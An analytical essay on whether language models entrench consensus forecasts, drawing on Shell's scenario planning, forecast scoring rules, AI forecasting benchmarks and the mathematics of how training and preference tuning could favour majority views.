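# Do Language Models Entrench Consensus Views in Forecasting and Strategy?

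## Official futures, forecasts and language models

Large language models are programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. Companies, governments and investors use them to estimate what will happen (whether a central bank will cut rates, whether a ceasefire will hold) and for advice on how to respond. Because the models learn from what people have written, they may favour the future that most informed people already expect. If so, planners who rely on them would keep hearing the prevailing view, which might then become harder to change even where it is wrong. Here, "entrenchment" means this hardening of a consensus through reliance on models.

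Organizations had trouble escaping their own expectations long before they had language models. Scenario planning, a method of preparing for several different futures at once, developed in response, and its practitioners call the expectations they are trying to dislodge the "official future". *What If?*, the Monitor Institute's 2004 guide to the method, uses the term for a group's implicit, shared expectations about the outside world once somebody has spelled them out. Planners also use it for those expectations while they are still tacit, which is when they have the most influence, because nobody argues for an assumption that everyone shares, and so nobody argues against it. Peter Schwartz, who ran the scenario team at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the early 1980s, brought the method to a wide readership with his book *The Art of the Long View*. In *Planning for Multiple Futures*,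 a review of the book, O'Keefe (2000) warned that people who presume one outcome never test their decisions against any other.

### Shell before the 1973 oil shock

The standard example of an official future is Shell's, and the standard account of it is *Scenarios* (1985) by Pierre Wack, who directed the company's scenario work in the 1970s. In 1965 Shell introduced a computerized system called Unified Planning Machinery, which planned the whole chain from the oil well to the petrol station six years ahead, the first year in detail and the other five in outline. Wack judged that managers had unconsciously designed it for a world of "more of the same". Oil demand had always grown faster than the economy, so a refinery built too early was a small mistake that a year or two of normal growth would correct. In Shell's official future, demand would keep growing this way, and the business would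 consist of finding oil, building refineries, ordering tankers and expanding markets.

Shell's structure protected this view. It had two parent companies, two headquarters, very independent national businesses and a committee of managing directors instead of a chief executive. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) point out in *Living in the Futures* that, with this structure, Shell ran on consensus and its picture of the future stayed largely unspoken, which made it hard to change.

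Shell had evidence against the steady expansion it was planning for. Its own long-range studies in the late 1960s concluded that the oil market would turn from a buyers' market into a sellers' market, with almost no spare production capacity. The reasoning started from the producing countries' interests. Saudi Arabia had the oil to meet the growth in demand but could not usefully spend the income, and oil left in the ground would hold its value better than money in a bank during inflation. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would soon begin to shrink, so it would do better to raise prices than to pump more. Wack's team found no country with both ample reserves and an ample need for cash, though Shell's plans depended on there being one.

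In September 1972 Shell's planners presented scenarios to top management. One family of scenarios described a supply disruption around 1975. Another described what would have to be true for the managers' expectation of continued growth to hold. The planners called one of these the "three miracles" scenario. First, exploration would have to succeed everywhere at once, although Shell's geologists gave each oil province only a 30 percent chance of yielding the necessary reserves. Second, the producing countries would have to deplete their only valuable resource to suit their customers. Third, with no spare capacity left anywhere, there would have to be no wars, accidents or unexpected peaks in demand. Managers who had never questioned that growth could now see what they had been assuming.

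The scenarios impressed Shell's managers, but Wack estimated that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on them in the following months. The embargo persuaded the rest. It came in October 1973, about two years earlier than the scenarios had placed the disruption.

Wack had an obvious stake in this story, and historians have become more skeptical of it. According to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a study based on the scenario archives, the management literature made the story into a myth, and economic historians on Shell's payroll helped turn the scenarios into a global brand. A study at Shell's rival BP had also foreseen that the producers' cartel OPEC would constrain supply, so Shell's planners were less unusual than the myth implies. Shell also used its scenarios to alert Western governments to OPEC and to shape opinion about the future of oil. These are good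 reasons to doubt how much the scenarios achieved, but *Ghost in a Shell* also confirms that the forecasts in Shell's planning system showed steady expansion, which is the part of the story that matters here.

### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and it is most useful when it includes a probability, such as a 70 percent chance that oil will cost more in December than it does today. A scenario is a detailed description of one possible future, with no claim that it will happen, and planners use it to test how a plan would fare in that future. Shell still warns readers that its scenarios are not expectations of what will happen, "or even what will probably happen". The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* similarly defines a scenario as a consistent and plausible picture of a possible future.

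Shell's 1973 scenarios show how such a test works. Alongside their main scenarios, the planners wrote two "phantom" ones in which the oil shock arrived five or fifteen years late. They thought both were illusions, too unlikely to be of use to a forecaster, but included them to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared for a shock that failed to come. They chose the two delays to match how long it took to bring a new oil facility into service and how long it took to pay it off.

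In practice, scenarios and forecasts are not always distinct. Wilkinson and Kupers report that when Shell's planners offered three scenarios, managers tended to take the middle one as a best guess, which turned the exercise back into forecasting. From 1989, two scenarios became the norm. Wack himself had moved from scenarios to a forecast of the oil shock by 1973, when he regarded it as certain and only its date and size as open.

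The distinction still matters because the same answer can be a good forecast and a poor basis for a plan. Anyone who predicted in 1971 that demand for oil would grow the next year was right. Wack complained that forecasts are right most of the time, because the world mostly does not change, and that this record leads people to trust them at the turning points, where whole strategies depend on them. Among other evidence, he cited forecasts made in the summer of 1981 for the American economy in 1982. The median forecast from five prominent forecasters was for growth of 2.1 percent, but output fell by 1.8 percent.

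### How to judge a forecast

That median is an example of a consensus forecast, a single number that summarizes the view most informed people hold. One common way to get a consensus forecast is to ask many people for a probability and take the median, the middle value when the answers are sorted, which a few wild guesses barely change. Another is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out only if some event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar trades at 70 cents, observers read the price as a 70 percent probability. According to *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*, American intelligence agencies were running classified prediction markets by 2010, with employees betting based on top-secret information.

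Much of what researchers know about the accuracy of such methods comes from a public tournament that the agencies' research arm, IARPA, funded between 2011 and 2015. Five university teams competed to predict the outcomes of hundreds of geopolitical and economic questions, most of which resolved within a year. Thousands of people made more than a million forecasts, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*. One of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers from around the world. Its most accurate volunteers became known as superforecasters and are now the usual human benchmark for AI forecasters.

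The tournament's organizers ranked the teams by the Brier score, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. Brier (1950), a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, after his profession had argued for half a century over how to grade weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better.

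| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| 0.6 | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

Confidence earns a little when it is right and costs a lot when it is wrong. Over many questions, the forecaster who always says 0.9 beats the one who always says 0.6 only if the events happen more than three times in four. Somebody who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25 every time, which makes 0.25 a handy mark for knowing nothing. (Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles all these figures, and some published results use that scale.)

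Squaring the error also rewards honest forecasts. If an event has a true probability *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. But the penalty for calling a rare event impossible is tiny. If an event has a 5 percent chance of happening, a forecaster who says so has an expected score of 0.0475, while one who calls it impossible has an expected score of 0.05. A habit of dismissing unlikely events therefore barely changes an average Brier score, even if one of those events would ruin the organization that asked for the forecasts.

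Calibration is a separate test. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. In a worked example by Kolassa, 12 of 64 forecasts gave a probability of 0.75, and 9 of those 12 events happened, which is exactly the predicted rate. But 8 forecasts gave a probability of zero, and 2 of those events happened. The Brier score for all 64 forecasts is 0.199.

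A useful forecaster has to be well calibrated and also tell likely events from unlikely ones. In Kolassa's example, 30 of the 64 events happened, so a forecaster who answered 0.47 to every question would have been perfectly calibrated but scored 0.249, about as badly as someone who knew nothing. People can learn both skills. Weather forecasters are well calibrated, probably because they often find out whether they were right, and the Good Judgment Project's forecasters were too, according to *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*.

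### Language models as forecasters

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, they train it to predict each next word or word fragment in an enormous collection of text from what comes before. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the fragment that really came next a slightly higher probability. The resulting model can continue almost any passage plausibly, including one that begins "The price of oil next year will". In the second stage, post-training, developers turn this model into one that answers questions. They have it produce answers and strengthen the tendencies behind those that human raters prefer or that pass a measurable test, such as whether a program runs or a forecast came true.

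A language model's training text stops at some date, so an AI forecasting system supplies more recent news. The system searches for recent articles on the question and adds them to a prompt that includes instructions on how to reason and requests a probability. Answers to the same question vary between attempts, so the system usually runs the prompt several times, sometimes on several different models, and averages the results. For example, answers of 0.55, 0.58, 0.62, 0.65 and 0.70 would give a forecast of 0.62. Some systems also include the current market price, which puts the consensus forecast in the prompt.

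### The argument in six premises

The case for thinking that language models entrench the consensus runs as follows.

1. **Models learn the mainstream view.** Most of what people write about the future repeats the expected one, and training on that text, followed by training on answers that people approve of, makes the expected future the model's default.
2. **Their forecasts follow it.** Asked for a probability, a model gives a number close to the consensus forecast and adds little that the crowd did not already know.
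3. **The mainstream view fails in extreme cases.** It is least reliable when a trend breaks or when the outcome lies far from what people expected, and a model that follows it fails there too.
4. **Different models fail together.** Models from different companies learn from much the same text by much the same methods, so they are wrong on the same questions and in the same direction.
5. **Users absorb it.** People who consult a model move their own opinions towards its answer, and go on holding the new opinion.
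6. **Planning narrows.** Organizations whose staff have taken in the same expected future consider fewer alternatives, and the official future becomes harder to challenge.

The first three premises could all be true without any entrenchment. A model that only repeated the market price would be harmless to planners who already knew the price and looked elsewhere for reasons to doubt it. The argument also needs the claims about users and planning to show how an unoriginal model leads to a consensus that nobody can shift. If models made different mistakes, an organization could protect itself by asking a second one, but the fourth premise rules this out.

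## What it means to favour the consensus

A language model can favour the consensus in four ways, which often lead to different forecasts. It can follow the crowd, giving a probability close to the market price or to the median of a group of forecasters. It can show status quo bias, giving too much probability to nothing changing. It can predict that the recent trend will continue. Or it can repeat the popular story, the account of the future that appears most often in news and commentary, whether or not anyone would bet on it.

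Suppose a share has risen from $60 to $100 over the past year, and somebody asks where the price will be in three months. The table shows invented probabilities, in percent, that a model with each tendency might give.

| Tendency | Below $90 | $90 to $110 | Above $110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the crowd's number (here, market prices) | 25 | 45 | 30 |
| Status quo bias | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| Trend continuation | 5 | 30 | 65 |
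| Repeating the popular story (here, a bubble about to burst) | 60 | 30 | 10 |

Trend continuation favours a price above $110 because three more months of growth at the same pace would take the share price to about $114. The popular story points down because newspapers in this example have spent weeks warning of a bubble, but it would point up if they had been praising the company.

On many questions the four tendencies lead to the same answer. If inflation has stayed at 2 percent for years and everyone expects it to stay there, a forecast of 2 percent fits all of them, so it doesn't show which ones the forecaster has. Whether a forecast follows the status quo or a trend can also depend on what one measures. Shell's managers in the 1960s expected demand for oil to keep growing, which meant a large change in the amount of oil but no change in the growth rate.

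Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for people and for AI systems ("bots"), has published a case with the same ambiguity, a question about whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl. Musk had attended in the two previous years, and the site's professional forecasters gave a probability of 78 percent. The bots gave 20 percent, and one of them noted that no public report mentioned any plan to go. Musk did not attend. Metaculus concluded that the bots had put more weight on the status quo, but the status quo could equally mean that Musk would attend, as he had in the previous two years.

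### When following the crowd is right

Agreeing with the crowd is often the best thing a forecaster can do. Take a forecast of next year's oil price, and suppose that neither the crowd nor the forecaster tends to guess too high or too low. The crowd's error has a variance (the average squared error) of 1, and the forecaster's own error has a variance of 4, so the forecaster typically misses by twice as much. If the two errors are independent, a mix that gives the crowd a weight of *w* has an error variance of

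*w*² × 1 + (1 − *w*)² × 4

The mix's error variance is lowest when *w* is 0.8, where it is 0.80, compared with 1 for the crowd alone. A forecaster who privately expects $90 when the crowd expects $80 should therefore say $82. An even split would have a variance of 1.25, which is worse than copying the crowd.

The best weight on the crowd is higher still if the forecaster and the crowd tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, that weight is (4 − 2ρ)/(5 − 4ρ), which reaches 100 percent when ρ is 0.5. At that point the forecaster's own view adds nothing to the crowd's, even though it contains real knowledge.

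*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, estimated such weights from real questions. On heavily traded markets, the price was more accurate than the system, but the best mix, which gave the system about a third of the weight, was more accurate than either alone. A system can also use the price as an input. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which describes another AI forecasting system, calls the crowd's estimate the most powerful single input on market questions.

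Expecting little to change can be equally sensible. Wilson and Bash, who work at Metaculus, wrote a standard prompt for its bots which reminds the model that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". A bot built on their template finished fourth in a tournament in the third quarter of 2024. Past frequencies show why the advice works. *Agentic Forecasting* calculated how often the answer was "yes" for different types of question in ForecastBench, a public benchmark for AI forecasters. For questions about whether a count from the conflict monitor ACLED would increase, the figure was 23 percent. A model that gave each of these questions a 23 percent chance would never predict an increase, but it would not be biased towards the status quo.

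The weighting example assumed that the crowd has no systematic bias, but some crowds are biased. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. The traders were mostly strangers who knew little about the person beyond the goal. A model that copied those prices would also be too optimistic. Official futures can have the same bias, since they usually assume that the organization's own projects will succeed.

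### When agreement becomes entrenchment

A language model therefore entrenches a consensus only if it favours the consensus more than accuracy warrants, users shift their views towards its answers, and the consensus becomes harder to correct as a result.

Researchers can detect an excessive lean towards the consensus only if they know how the questions turned out. In the oil example, a forecaster who gave the crowd 95 percent of the weight would have an error variance of 0.91, when 0.80 was possible. But a forecaster whose errors were correlated at 0.5 with the crowd's would be right to copy the crowd exactly. Their forecasts alone would look much the same.

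How far a user moves towards a model's forecast is easier to measure. A user who starts at 40 percent, reads a forecast of 60 percent and settles on 50 percent has moved halfway. But this movement does not entrench the consensus if the model's view is unusual, and a user who already holds the consensus view cannot move towards it.

The condition that the consensus becomes harder to correct is the least obvious, because a model can improve every individual forecast and still make the crowd's average worse. Suppose 100 people make independent forecasts, each with an error variance of 25. Their average has a variance of only 0.25 because most of their errors cancel out. Now suppose they all consult the same model, whose error variance is 1 and whose errors are unrelated to theirs, and each moves their forecast halfway towards the model's. Each person's error variance falls from 25 to 6.5, but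 the variance of their average rises from 0.25 to 0.31 because they now share the model's error. Adding more people also helps much less. The average of a thousand independent forecasts would have a variance of 0.025, but if all thousand forecasters consult the model, the variance cannot fall below 0.25.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) raises the same concern about AI-assisted forecasting. It describes this as a new form of social influence, because many people privately consult a single authoritative source. Since they consult it privately, they may not know that they share a source, and would then take their agreement as confirmation.

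A consensus can also be slow to correct for reasons unrelated to language models. In *Crowds Believe in You*, observers' first-day trades moved prices only about half as far towards the eventual outcome in markets on people's own goals as in markets on outside events. To attribute such slowness to a model, a researcher would have to compare how quickly users and non-users of the model change their opinions after contrary news.

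### Which way the models lean

The evidence on models' own errors does not fit a simple status quo bias. In an early study, a model had the opposite problem and relied too heavily on the latest returns. Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns*, gave GPT-4o, then one of the most capable models, 12 weeks of returns for ten unnamed shares and asked it to rank them by how they would do the next week. They repeated this for 1,283 contests that people had already entered on the website Forcerank. GPT-4o gave the latest week more than ten times the weight of the week before it, while the human contestants gave it about three times the weight. Both expected recent trends to continue, but recent winners tended to fall back, and the shares GPT-4o ranked higher did, if anything, worse than those it ranked lower.

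Chen and colleagues also asked for forecasts of the next month's return on about 10,000 occasions. GPT-4o expected 2.2 percent on average, when the past returns in its prompt averaged 1.4 percent and the actual returns averaged 1.1 percent. It almost never forecast a loss. It was much better at judging the range of outcomes: its 80 percent intervals contained the actual return 77 percent of the time. (In an earlier survey that asked finance chiefs about the market as a whole, their intervals managed 36 percent.)

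These experiments measure trend continuation and general optimism about shares. They cannot measure crowd-following or the influence of popular stories, because the model saw no company names, news or human rankings. Its rankings somewhat resembled the contestants' (a correlation of 0.28), but it could not have copied them.

Extrapolation seems to have been weaker in some larger models of the same period. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested models on artificial series in which each value was a constant plus a fixed fraction of the previous value, plus a random shock. If the fraction is 0.5 and the latest value is 10 above average, the best forecast is 5 above average. Somebody who thinks the fraction is 0.8 will forecast 8 above average. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Bini and colleagues class as smaller models, overestimated the fraction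 in this way, while GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the true one. Economists call this mistake over-extrapolation, but in a series like this it amounts to expecting the current level to last, so it could be mistaken for status quo bias. With share returns, expecting a high level to last means forecasting that the price will keep climbing.

More recent models have erred towards caution. *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that supplies models with price histories and recent news, tested predictions of how far shares in 40 mid-sized companies would move over three or six months. Models chose one of five classes, from "strong down" to "strong up", where "strong" meant a move of more than 15 percent and "neutral" meant less than 5 percent either way. Strong moves made up 73 percent of the real outcomes, but Claude Opus 4.6, with the news in its prompt,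 predicted them in less than 0.5 percent of attempts and chose a moderate rise in 69 percent. Gemini 3.1 Flash, with prices alone, chose "neutral" 84 percent of the time. At six months, Opus 4.6 picked the right class in 6 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

A forecaster could have done better without foreseeing the direction of these moves. Suppose a share's return over a year has a standard deviation of 60 percent, which is plausible for volatile companies like these. Over six months, the standard deviation is about 42 percent. If returns are normally distributed and the forecaster has no idea which way the price will go, a strong rise and a strong fall each have a 36 percent chance, while each of the three milder classes has only about 9 percent. A forecaster who chooses "neutral" as the modest answer is therefore choosing one of the least likely classes.

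The cautious models all predicted too narrow a range. This differs from status quo bias, because Opus 4.6 usually predicted a rise. LEAF collected single choices instead of probabilities, so its results cannot show whether a model gave large moves a low probability or chose the middle as the safe answer. Tan and colleagues blame their own fixed thresholds as well as the models, though they chose not to adjust the thresholds afterwards to suit one volatile period. The newer Claude Opus 5 reached 38 percent at six months with news, but only 14 percent at three months.

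When Tan and colleagues tested forecasts of the exact share prices of large companies three days ahead, repeating the last price was the most accurate method. Its average error was 2.54 percent, compared with 2.61 percent for the best language model, Claude Sonnet 5 with news. So today's price can be the best single guess even when a large move is likely, and a planner who asks only for that guess will not learn about the likely move.

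Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, report a different bias. They wrote 60 short scenarios on subjects such as exams, business projects and health habits, then asked each model separately for the probabilities of success and failure. By their measure, 14 of the 16 models were too optimistic and the other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were too pessimistic.

The measure does not support that description. It is the probability of success minus (100 minus the probability of failure). This equals the sum of the two probabilities minus 100, so swapping them leaves the score unchanged. A model that gives success 50 percent and failure 70 percent scores +20, which counts as optimism, while a much more optimistic model that gives success 90 percent and failure 10 percent scores zero. Cho and Koshiyama concede part of this when they describe GPT-5.4-mini, one of their most "optimistic"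 models, as inflating both probabilities.

A positive score on OptimismBench shows that a model overrates whatever outcome the question names, good or bad. Forecasting questions usually name a change ("Will the central bank cut rates?"), so such a model would overestimate the chance that the status quo changes. But the benchmark's scenarios are fictional and have no outcomes or crowd forecasts, so it can measure only whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate or close to the consensus.

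*OptimismBench* offers some evidence on stories. Cho and Koshiyama added one sentence to a scenario, for example that a company's founder had ten years of experience in the industry or had never run a startup. The gap in probability between the favourable and unfavourable versions was 20.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of that movement is reasonable, since experience is relevant, but without a true probability nobody can tell how much. Real questions are a better test. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding recent news to the prompt sometimes made forecasts worse, partly because models anchored on rumours and gave too much weight to the latest events. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) uses this sensitivity, treating models as instruments for measuring how far slanted coverage shifts a probability.

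Language models' advice about what to do may be biased in a different way from their forecasts. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which of two everyday options would be better for someone. Labelling one option as the status quo, explicitly at random, had no confirmed effect, while a recommendation from an informed adviser shifted the answers by more than five percentage points in every model. This is sensible, because a random label carries no information and good advice does. But Jhang's tests cannot rule out a small effect from the label, and earlier results conflict. Malberg and colleagues (2025) found that models preferred change on average, while Horton and colleagues (2023) found that they preferred the status quo.

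Models follow a number most clearly when the prompt states it. On 15 *OptimismBench* items that stated a probability, such as an acceptance rate of 25 percent, every model repeated it, so the supposed optimism found in the benchmark disappeared. A market price, unlike these stated probabilities, may be wrong. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which tested models with market prices in their prompts, found that most stayed close to the market but gave less extreme probabilities. Its comparison covers only events that happened, so it cannot distinguish general caution from a lean towards "no". The late-2024 tournament in Metaculus' *Q4 AI Benchmarking: Bots Are Closing the Gap* covered both kinds of outcome. The bots gave lower probabilities than the professionals to events that happened and higher ones to events that did not, which suggests that they were hedging towards the middle rather than favouring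 the status quo in particular.

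## How training could favour the majority view

In the first stage of training, developers grade a language model only on how well it predicts text, usually by cross-entropy. At each point in the training text, the model gives every possible next word fragment a probability. Its loss is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. Training lowers the average loss.

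Suppose the training text includes 100 articles about a coming election. Eighty predict outcome A, 20 predict outcome B, and nothing before the prediction shows which way an article will go. A model that gives A a probability of *q* has an average loss of

−0.8 log *q* − 0.2 log(1 − *q*)

With natural logarithms, this comes to 0.69 if *q* is 0.5, 0.50 if *q* is 0.8 and 0.64 if *q* is 0.95. The minimum is at exactly *q* = 0.8, the share of articles that predict A. The formula does not include the chance that A will happen.

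The share of articles predicting an outcome could be quite different from the chance their writers give it. If all 100 writers think A has a 60 percent chance and each predicts the more likely outcome, all 100 articles will predict A. If editors like alarming forecasts, most articles may predict a crash that few of their writers think is likely.

One might hope that training would somehow favour the truth anyway. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. When the wrong answers were random, the largest model in the main experiment gave the right answer 59 percent of the probability, compared with 50 percent for simply matching frequencies. When the wrong answers all followed one false rule, this advantage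 disappeared. And when the false rule supplied 80 percent of the answers, the wrong answer came out as likelier in 90 percent of pairs. (One false rule, which spoiled only a single step of the working, did lose ground to the truth.)

Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger. But an official future resembles the consistent false rule, because everyone who believes in it tells the same story, while people who doubt it often expect different things. If the 20 dissenting articles predict ten different outcomes, each gets only 2 percent.

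*Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) provides similar evidence from real text. It estimated how many documents in public training collections supported or opposed each of 12 disputed medical claims. Models' tendency to repeat a claim followed the share of documents in favour more closely than the number in favour. In one collection, about 46,000 documents linked vaccines to autism, but they made up only 31 percent of those that took a side. Only about 330 recommended magnets for arthritis, but they made up 66 percent, and none of the three models with public training text denied that claim. These models were small and are now old, but more training does not necessarily help. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that models' ability to tell what is true from what only sounds true did not improve steadily during training.

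But the model has learned the dissenting view too. Its 80/20 split applies only where the context gives no hint, and after "Sceptics point out that", B may be the likelier continuation. In Jia and colleagues' tests, general-purpose models supported a claim in 10 percent of answers when asked whether there was any evidence for it, but in 31 percent when asked how the effect worked, as if it were established. So users can get a minority view by asking for it, but they have to know that one exists, and asking for it doesn't make the answer more likely to be true.

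### How preference training can sharpen the split

In post-training, developers often have people compare pairs of answers, and then fit a reward model, a second program that predicts which answers people will like. The standard method adjusts the language model to maximize

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is an answer and *r* is its predicted rating. E stands for the average over the answers the model gives. π is the model in training and π_ref is the original. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets the penalty for moving. The solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

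π_ref(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)

The original probabilities therefore survive, multiplied by a factor that grows with the rating.

Xiao, Li and colleagues showed in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) that this method can suppress minority views even if the reward model describes people's preferences perfectly. Without the penalty, a model would always give the answer that 51 percent of raters prefer, even if the other 49 percent prefer a different one. The penalty prevents this but carries over the original model's leanings. In the election example, suppose raters choose A over B 70 percent of the time. Under the standard statistical model of such choices, and with β set to 1, the trained model's odds are the original odds of 4 to 1 multiplied by the raters' odds of 7 to 3. That gives 28 to 3, or about 90 percent for A, which is more one-sided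 than either the articles or the raters.

Raters may also like an answer just because it sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias, and use the original model's own probabilities to measure how familiar an answer is. They write the rating as

*r* = *r*_true + α log π_ref

plus a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so cancels out. *r*_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the solution above makes each answer's probability proportional to

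π_ref^γ × exp(*r*_true/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If the answers are equally good, the second factor cancels, and training raises the original probabilities to a power above 1. With a power of 2, the election split becomes 0.8² to 0.2² (0.64 to 0.04), or about 94 to 6. The table shows A's new probability, in percent, for other powers and starting points.

| Original probability of A | Power 1.5 | Power 2 | Power 3 |
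|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 65 | 69 | 77 |
| 80 | 89 | 94 | 98 |
| 95 | 99 | 99.7 | 99.99 |

Rarer views shrink proportionally more. At a power of 2, a view that began at 20 percent shrinks by a factor of more than 3, while one that began at 5 percent shrinks by a factor of 18.

To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 when they measured typicality with one original model and 0.65 with another, with a standard error of 0.07 in both cases. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when it was one standard deviation more typical than its rival than when it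 was one standard deviation less typical. In four other preference datasets, people preferred the more typical answer 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, though Zhang and colleagues could not control for correctness there.

This is good evidence that the bias exists, but it doesn't show that the power is close to 2. The estimates of α use the average log-probability per word fragment, while the formula needs the total for the whole answer, so 0.57 can't be substituted directly into γ. β also depends on the developer. The bias concerns wording, so a bold forecast in familiar phrases might count as more typical than a conventional one in odd phrases. Zhang and colleagues did not test forecasting. Still, raters usually cannot check a forecast when they rate it, which leaves more room for familiarity to influence their ratings.

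Other parts of post-training may narrow a model's answers more than preference training does. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from an open family of models at successive stages of training. The diversity score fell from 45 percent for the original model to 21 percent after fine-tuning on example answers, and then to 11 percent after preference training. Most of the loss therefore came before training on raters' preferences began.

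However, fine-tuning on examples need not have this effect. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared four small models with real survey respondents. In three of the models, two answers to the same question matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did. After fine-tuning on enough real responses, all four came close to the human rate. On programming tasks, some of the models gave more varied answers than people before fine-tuning. But a model that matched people's answers perfectly would only return to the 80/20 split. Skobelev and colleagues also note that more preference data does not remove the distortions built into the preference-training objective.

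### Asking for the whole range

If post-training hides minority views without erasing them, a different prompt might bring them back. In verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks the model for several answers at once, each with a probability. A typical prompt requests five answers sampled either from the full distribution or only from its tails, where each answer has a probability below 10 percent. Across poems, stories and jokes, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time.

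The probabilities that come with these answers may not be good forecasts. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state, direct requests mostly produced a few states, such as California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities closely followed how often each state's name appears in a public training collection. That is a success if the aim is to recover what the model learned from text. In a forecast, the equivalent result would be the share of articles that predict B, which may be far from B's real chance.

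Asking for probabilities may not be necessary to get more answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized-sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 78 percent with verbalized sampling and 93 percent with the plain request. For a small Llama model, the figures were 89 and 92 percent.

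### Stated probabilities

The sharpening formula describes how often a model writes a given answer, not the probability it states. If the most familiar reply to "How likely is A?" is "about 65 percent", sharpening makes the model give that answer more consistently, but doesn't raise the figure to 80. Preference training could therefore make a model's stories about the future less varied while leaving its numerical forecasts cautious, which would fit the hedging towards the middle that Metaculus found in its bots.

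Models also tend to reason before stating a probability. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra told models to list reasons for "no" and for "yes", rate their strength, settle on an initial probability and then check it for overconfidence. When asked whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on June 13, 2025, one model answered "no". It based this on the index's struggle to pass 6,000 and the few trading days left, not on how many articles predicted a rise.

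A model that reasons therefore won't necessarily turn 80 articles in 100 into a forecast of 80 percent, but its forecast still depends on the articles. The model learned from the same text which considerations people usually raise and how much weight they give them. The reasons it lists also may not reflect how it arrived at the number. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models Karkar and Chopra tested, gave only its final answers, even though the prompt asked for reasons.

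### What news search adds

When a forecasting system adds recent articles to its prompt, the prompt reflects the slant of the search results. If 80 percent of the available articles predict A and the rest predict B, a random selection of ten has an 11 percent chance of including none that predict B. Real searches are not random, and if they favour prominent articles they may miss B more often. Several of the ten may also repeat the same agency report, which makes one piece of evidence look like many.

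Karkar and Chopra asked four models 150 questions from early 2025, both without news and with up to ten news extracts from before each question opened. On a question about the S&P 500, a model changed a correct "no" to a wrong "yes" after reading headlines about "record highs" and analysts' targets of 6,100. Karkar and Chopra call this recency bias. On whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150 percent by the end of June, a model switched from "no" to "yes" after reading that such a rise was likely, though nobody had enacted it. They describe this as anchoring on rumours. Another question asked when applications would open for MATS, an academic programme. The search returned pages about the Mid-America Trucking Show, a more prominent meaning of the acronym, so the model answered about that instead.

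These are single examples, and Karkar and Chopra did not count how often each mistake occurred. Two of the mistakes pushed the forecast towards change, so they are examples of models giving too much weight to the current story, not of status quo bias.

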